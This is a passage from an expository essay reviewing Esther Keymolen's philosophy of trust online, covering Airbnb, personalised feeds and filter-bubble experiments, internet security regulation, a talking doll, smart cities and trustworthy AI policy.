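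Codification adds a risk that trust between host and guest cannot remove. In New York State, residents could let their homes for less than 30 days only if they stayed there too. In 2013 a city board fined one host, Nigel Warren, $2,400, then threw out the fine on appeal because his roommate had been at home. Another host asked on Airbnb's blog, "Should we all pull our listings till we know?" In October 2014 the state's attorney general reported that 72 per cent of the listings were illegal, a finding Airbnb disputed. Regulators have since made platforms help with enforcement. In September 2023 New York City began barring them from processing bookings for unregistered hosts, and an EU regulation requires platforms to share rental data from 20 May 2026 with authorities in areas that register hosts.

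Keymolen shows convincingly that Airbnb does far more than introduce people. Her material doesn't establish how much a host's willingness to admit a stranger depends on the company. A host who would stop hosting if Airbnb withdrew its insurance is relying largely on the system, while one who would continue is trusting guests. Researchers could distinguish these hosts through an experiment, but not by studying Airbnb's policies.

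### A world too familiar to share

In the Airbnb chapter, Keymolen says personalised search helps make trust possible, because random results from all over the world would overwhelm people (p. 213). In the next chapter, she argues that too much personalisation can undermine trust. She draws on research about online advertising and search, with Google as her main example.

Keymolen's account of the construction of personalised services follows the legal scholar Frederik Borgesius. A company collects data about what people do online, often with cookies, and stores them under an identifier. Software looks for patterns that predict what each person will click on. The company may pass the results to others, and somebody then shows the person an advertisement or a page that fits the profile. This is why shoes that someone looked at in one online shop turn up on an unrelated website.

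Google had reason to build such profiles, since advertisers provided 89 per cent of its revenue in 2014. European law usually required users' consent to this profiling, but people click "agree" without reading. Google stated in its privacy policy that it personalised results, but did not explain how a profile led to particular results. Users could hardly work this out, because they had no unfiltered Internet to compare with their own.

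The argument about trust starts from the familiar world, where people take for granted, among other things, that others see the world more or less as they do. They maintain this assumption by encountering other people's views and adjusting their own. Plessner contrasted this open human world with the closed surroundings of an animal, which perceives only what its body equips it to notice. Keymolen thinks profiling pushes people towards similarly closed surroundings (pp. 246–247). What they see reflects their own preferences instead of a meeting of perspectives, and it stays the same because little in it conflicts with what they already believe. They may become surer of themselves while finding other people harder to understand and trust.

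Keymolen describes a tendency and does not claim that it is complete. She mentions research in which only 17.5 per cent of search results were personalised, but replies that many personalised services together could have the effect that one alone does not. Whether she is right depends on whether personalised feeds in fact narrow what people see and harden their views, whether people lose the sense of sharing a world, and whether they trust each other less because of it.

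In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested whether the social network's feed affects users' political views. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned American users to the feed chosen by X's algorithm or to a chronological feed of the accounts they followed. After about seven weeks, 4,965 users completed a final survey. Among those who had used the chronological feed before the experiment, switching to the algorithm moved opinions on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations, a small shift. Switching also made them 7.4 percentage points less likely to think well of Ukraine's president. Hostility between supporters of the two parties did not change.

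This fits Keymolen's account only in part. The algorithm raised the conservative share of the political posts that Democrats saw from 5.4 to 9.3 per cent, so it did not simply give people more of their own side. But it favoured activists from each user's own side, and it showed posts from news organisations, which people of different views might have had in common, 58 per cent less often. The feed also changed opinions, whereas Keymolen expected it to keep them fixed, although the change seems to have come from Republicans and independents, who were readier to accept conservative messages.

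Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues think this is partly because people keep following accounts the algorithm led them to, though they grant that those who had chosen the chronological feed may have differed in unmeasured ways. The comparison is also limited for Keymolen's purposes because a chronological feed is personal too. Each user decides whom to follow, so nobody in the experiment had a feed that everyone shared.

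Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested more directly whether one-sided material hardens people's views. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, they report four experiments on a copy of YouTube with nearly 9,000 participants. An earlier version by Liu, Baum and colleagues (2023), *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization*, describes the method used in three of them. Participants watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose what to watch next from four recommendations, up to five videos in total. For some participants, most recommendations took the same side as the video they had just seen, while others got an equal mix. The slanted recommendations changed what people watched but had little effect on their views.

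That is evidence against a quick effect, but it is little evidence about the slow one Keymolen has in mind, because participants watched for an average of 23 minutes, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*. Liu and colleagues say they did not test long exposure.

Keymolen treats a narrower world and a less shared one as parts of the same development, but one can occur without the other. *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* (2025) reports that when the Norwegian newspaper Aftenposten added some personalised recommendations, its readers' choices became more diverse and less concentrated on articles that were already popular. Those readers probably have fewer articles in common, even though they read a wider range. The newspaper's editors kept control of much of the site, so a service without editors might produce a different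 result.

Some users also seem to know that others see something different. *Making Sense of Audience Change* (2026) examines comments by users of Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social network. Some compared their homepages and described separate circles with little contact between them, while others complained that unwanted topics kept coming through. At least on that platform, these users no longer assume that others see what they see, but their comments don't show whether they trust people less. The experiments on X and YouTube don't settle this either, because the closest thing to trust they measured was hostility towards the other party. The last step of Keymolen's argument, that separate worlds weaken trust, remains a hypothesis.

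Keymolen ends the chapter with remedies (pp. 248–251). Users could vary their habits online, and designers could show them how a service has profiled them. Designers could also mix in material that does not come from a person's profile, which she calls programmed serendipity. Purely random material would bore people, though, so the software would need some information about their interests to surprise them. It would therefore depend on the profiling it was meant to offset. She is "absolutely pessimistic" about what users can achieve alone, and thinks companies' willingness to cooperate will depend partly on the law.

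## Reception and later use, 2017 to 2026

After the book appeared, Keymolen worked mostly among lawyers, first at Leiden University's centre for law and digital technology and then at the Tilburg Institute for Law, Technology, and Society, which she now heads. In her later publications, she writes less about what trust is and more about what governments and companies should do about it.

The book found some readers outside the university. The TodaysArt festival's page *Esther Keymolen* (2017) introduces her through the book. Among philosophers, Ess (2020) cites it once, in the *Routledge Handbook of Trust and Philosophy* chapter *Trust and Information and Communication Technologies*, for the point that trusting means taking a risk people often cannot avoid. Specialists evidently knew the book, but this citation does not show that its argument influenced them, since almost any theory of trust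 would support the same point.

Ess's chapter is more useful as a rival account. Like Keymolen, he bases trust on a view of human nature, but he takes his from the Danish philosopher and theologian K. E. Løgstrup. On this view, because people have bodies, others can hurt them and they cannot survive alone. Løgstrup also thought that people judge strangers by prejudice until they meet in person. Ess concludes that online contact, much of it in writing, is a poor setting for trust. Plessner's idea of mediated immediacy suggests the opposite. A meeting in person also depends on intermediaries, such as words and facial expressions, and the Internet only replaces some of these with others.

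In a note, Ess gives survey figures that neither view of human nature explains. In Denmark, 76 per cent of people agree that most people can be trusted, compared with 35.1 per cent in the United States. Danes and Americans have the same kind of body and face the same hiatus, so something else must cause the difference.

### Control and trust in Internet security

Governments that want a safer Internet often have rules built into the technology so that users cannot break them. Van den Berg and Keymolen (2017), in *Regulating security on the Internet*, examine this practice, which legal scholars call techno-regulation. Enforcement is cheap because it is automated, and nearly everyone complies. But users may not notice a rule, and then they cannot object to it. Van den Berg and Keymolen also argue that rules for ordinary users do nothing to stop hackers, criminals and spies, who look for weaknesses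 in any design and pose the greater danger.

That last argument goes too far. An employer that makes staff confirm each login on a second device restricts its own users but also makes a stolen password much less useful. The argument does show that a government cannot secure the Internet just by limiting what ordinary users can do.

Van den Berg and Keymolen propose trust as a further strategy and distinguish three ways it relates to security. First, trust is a goal of security, because trust needs a stable network. Second, existing security plans already depend implicitly on trust in staff to follow procedures, in users to look after their passwords, and in software that even experts do not fully understand. Third, an organisation can openly choose trust as a strategy. Google paid outsiders between $100 and $20,000 for reporting flaws in its products, and Airbnb asked users to flag suspicious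 behaviour instead of monitoring every interaction. Van den Berg and Keymolen do not recommend this everywhere, and say that control should come first in a nuclear plant.

The article keeps Luhmann's account of trust, the familiar world and Möllering's idea of suspension, but leaves out Plessner and the four Cs. In the book, people mostly find themselves trusting, whereas in the article a company weighs trust against other strategies and may choose it because doing all the checking itself would cost too much. The reward programmes are a doubtful example, because Google has to trust outsiders with very little. It does depend on them to report a flaw instead of selling it, but they could look for flaws without an invitation, and Google pays only after it has inspected what they found.

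The citation database Scopus records 27 citations of *Regulating security on the internet*, and the UN Office on Drugs and Crime lists the article as a resource for university teaching on cybercrime. These are signs of interest in the article rather than in the book.

### A talking doll

In *Can I still trust you, my dear doll?* (2019), Keymolen and Simone van der Hof, a professor of law at Leiden, use the four Cs to analyse Hello Barbie, a doll that holds conversations. A child presses a button and speaks, and the doll sends the recording over the Internet to a company called ToyTalk, whose software chooses a reply.

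The analysis of context draws on interviews that other researchers conducted with parents and children, evidence the book's own cases mostly lacked. Parents can listen to the recordings through an account, but children generally do not know this. One child who learned of it said, "That's pretty scary." The interviews suggest that the doll's clumsiness made parents less worried about what it might say. Keymolen and Van der Hof infer that a limited doll is more predictable and so easier to trust, but that this may change as the company uses the recordings to improve the doll.

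Under curation, Keymolen and Van der Hof list Mattel (which owns the Barbie brand), ToyTalk, the app stores and other service providers that Mattel does not name. They use the term "hybrid ownership" because these companies keep some control of the doll after the sale. The term is new, but the idea develops the book's argument that smart artefacts are never finished. It also usefully distinguishes owning a thing from controlling it, since the family has bought the doll but only the company can change how it works.

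Construction covers risks that a buyer cannot see. Security researchers had shown that an attacker could listen in through smart toys, make them misbehave or find out where a child was, although Keymolen and Van der Hof knew of no malicious attack. The family will notice if someone makes a doll swear, but not if someone copies its recordings. The Norwegian Consumer Council found that the Norwegian apps for two other toys, Cayla and i-Que, blocked words such as "homosexual" and "menstruation".

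The most original part of the article concerns codification. European data protection law relies on parents to consent to the use of a young child's data. Keymolen and Van der Hof argue that this can damage trust within the family. Children have to trust their parents to decide about data practices that the parents probably do not understand, and some may use a service that matters to them without telling their parents. The four Cs are helpful because they connect a legal rule to a relationship it was not meant to affect. But the article gives no evidence of how often children react this way.

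Keymolen and Van der Hof suggest that a doll should signal when it is recording and warn the family before it becomes more capable. They want parents and children to keep checking whether the doll does what they expect, because deciding once to trust a toy is not enough if the toy changes.

### Neighbours as sensors

In an opinion piece on cities that use sensors and data to manage public life, Keymolen (2019) contrasts trust, which helps people endure vulnerability, with data-driven systems, which are supposed to reduce it. She develops the contrast in *Can we negotiate?* (2019), written with Astrid Voorwinden. Strangers in a city have to settle disputes over space, services and rules, and trust helps them do this without knowing everything about each other. But cities that rely on data tend to turn residents into sources of information, with little say over its use.

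One example comes from Camden in the United States, where residents can watch their neighbourhood through surveillance cameras. If they see something suspicious, they contact a technician, who calls the police, so nobody sees them report it. Keymolen and Voorwinden see this as a shift from trust between citizens to control by a system. They also think such systems remove the human representatives whom Giddens placed at access points, which makes people's trust in the system more radical.

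This seems to conflict with the article on security, in which Keymolen and van den Berg had described governments as relying on trust when they ask citizens to report suspicious events. Both descriptions can be right, because the authorities trust the residents who report while the residents watch one another. A policy based on trust in one relationship may therefore weaken trust in another, so anyone who recommends trust as a strategy has to say who is to trust whom.

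*Can we negotiate?* still draws on Luhmann, system trust and the book's idea of invisible visibility, and adds the rule of law. It replaces the four Cs as its framework with three challenges to the city as a political community: the reduction of citizens to data, the invisibility of the systems, and a shift towards market values. As a remedy, Keymolen and Voorwinden propose negotiation, in which citizens take part as political subjects and the city accepts some vulnerability and is open about its systems. They think existing projects to increase participation do not achieve this, because citizens contribute data but cannot question the project itself.

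### Can people trust a thing?

In the doll article, Keymolen and Van der Hof say that whoever receives trust must have agency, but they also speak of trust in specific artefacts. Many philosophers would object to the second statement. In Ess's version, which draws on the philosophers Annette Baier and John Weckert, one person chooses to trust and the other chooses whether to honour that trust. On this view, people rely on a ladder but do not trust it, because whether it holds their weight depends on its materials and condition.

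Ess extends this to computers, including systems with some autonomy. He doubts that software can have practical judgement, the ability to decide which principle fits a particular case, and thinks machines lack real emotions and human bodies. He considers it deceptive to design a robot that wins trust by imitating feelings. Weckert himself, however, argues that some devices are or will become autonomous enough for people to trust them.

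Keymolen's work offers several partial replies to the objection. In the book, she mostly uses "confidence" for the attitude of someone absorbed in a working device, and confidence does not require the device to choose anything. *Can we negotiate?* adds that trust in a system is also trust in the people who run it. In the doll article, she and Van der Hof follow the philosopher Joseph Pitt, who thinks that trust in technology is too broad an idea and that one should ask which artefact people trust to do what. This makes the question clearer but does not meet the objection, because a particular artefact, such as a ladder, still cannot choose.

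Mediation allows a stronger reply, though it is a reconstruction and not Keymolen's own. Unlike a ladder, Hello Barbie remains connected after purchase to people who can change what it says, and it affects how much the family knows about them. Anyone who relies on the doll therefore depends on agents who could act otherwise, as the objection requires. But the reply works only for users who have some idea that these agents exist. A child who thinks that only the doll is listening does not trust ToyTalk, even though ToyTalk could let the child down.

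The American philosopher C. Thi Nguyen answers the objection differently, by denying that only agents can receive trust. In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* (2022), he argues that to trust something is to rely on it without questioning it. A climber who worries that a rope will break merely relies on it, while one who trusts the rope has stopped thinking about it and can attend to the rock. Nguyen thinks that people make such objects part of their own agency, much as they depend on their memory, and can therefore feel betrayed when an object fails. Such trust also makes them vulnerable, since a phone or search engine they no longer question can mislead them.

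Nguyen's trust is close to what Keymolen, following Luhmann, calls confidence, so part of the disagreement is about words. His warning also resembles hers about people who ask only whether an app works. They differ over disappointment. For Luhmann, disappointed people blame outside causes, while for Nguyen they can feel betrayed by the thing itself. On Nguyen's account, the advice to families with smart dolls also has a difficulty, because parents who keep checking whether the doll still deserves their trust have largely stopped trusting it. That may be the right attitude to a doll that its maker can change, but "trust" is then a poor name for it.

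### Trustworthy AI

The dispute matters in practice because European policy applies the word "trustworthy" to machines. In 2019 an expert group set up by the European Commission published guidelines for trustworthy AI, under which systems should be lawful, ethical and technically robust. On the strict view of trust, such systems could at most be reliable.

Keymolen avoids this problem in *Trustworthy tech companies* (2023) by asking what would make the companies trustworthy. A company consists of people as well as technology, and it can make promises and break them. Drawing on the philosopher Karen Jones, Keymolen requires a trustworthy company to give assurances, be competent and be committed to those who count on it.

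Users rarely deal with an app's makers, so she wants the app itself to give the assurances. Before people rely on it, it should make clear what it was built for, what data it was tested on, when not to use it, and where the company's interests conflict with the user's. This may mean interrupting the user, as with the warning she and Van der Hof proposed for dolls. Competence includes seeing the people behind the data. If a government holds more data about poor people than about rich people, for instance, a fraud detection system will tend to find its suspects among the poor.

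Commitment is the hardest requirement for a company to meet. Jones holds that trustworthy people act as expected because someone is counting on them. Keymolen doubts that a global company with shareholders can depend on this motive, so she looks to the law for others, such as the fear of fines. She thinks voluntary codes of ethics can help if somebody enforces them, but cites a survey of more than 160 AI ethics guidelines that found only ten had proper means of enforcement.

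The article no longer uses the four Cs, but it provides much of what they lacked, a standard for judging whether trust is justified. Its weakness is that users see only the assurances, and a dishonest company can also design a reassuring app, as Keymolen had warned in her earlier work. Someone else has to check the company's competence and commitment, and users have to rely on those checks, much as Luhmann's bank customers rely on audits. Keymolen acknowledges that nobody has tested her account empirically and suspects that few companies would meet its standard.

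Other researchers also think that policy on trustworthy AI pays too little attention to how people come to trust. *A Network Approach to Public Trust in Generative AI* (2025) argues that the European Commission's mainly technical and legal measures do not fully account for the social side of the technology. According to *Beyond Trustworthy AI* (2026), the EU's AI Act sets no explicit policy goal for human trust. Psychological research gives some support to Keymolen's practice of studying one service at a time. In *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) conclude that "trust in AI" is not a single thing and varies with the system, the person and the context.

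In *The trustification of AI*, Bareis proposes four dimensions of trustworthy AI: the user's view of AI as something like another person, the network of actors around it, governance, and the stories people tell about it. The first three roughly match Keymolen's context, curation and codification. The fourth has no equivalent among her four Cs, which is a real gap, because many people form expectations of AI from advertising and the news before they use it. Bareis, however, has no separate dimension for design. The resemblance between the two schemes does not show that he drew on her book.

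Keymolen returned to Plessner in her inaugural lecture as professor of the regulation of digital technology, on 19 April 2024. According to Tilburg University's *Regulation of technology calls for a different view of humans*, she argued that regulation assumes people who do not exist. Citizens are supposed to control their own data, but they accept cookies without reading the terms. Developers turn questions about fairness and dignity into technical problems with programmable answers. Civil servants check whether an algorithm discriminates, but that does not help people who fit none of its categories. Politicians turn to scientists for answers that only democratic debate can give.

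In the book, Keymolen used Plessner's philosophy to explain why people need trust. In the lecture, she uses it to argue that the law should protect people's ability to keep changing how they live. She therefore wants regulators to try to prevent failures and also to plan for them by providing alternatives, checks and balances, and ways to stop using a system. This would help people who now put up with a service because leaving is too hard, though the university's summary does not cover who would pay for the alternatives.

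Keymolen was also on the programme of the Amsterdam Trust Summit in August 2025. In her profile for CPDP, a conference on privacy and data protection, she still says that she applies the book's model to particular cases, and adds that she now studies what trust and trustworthiness mean for someone using an AI application.
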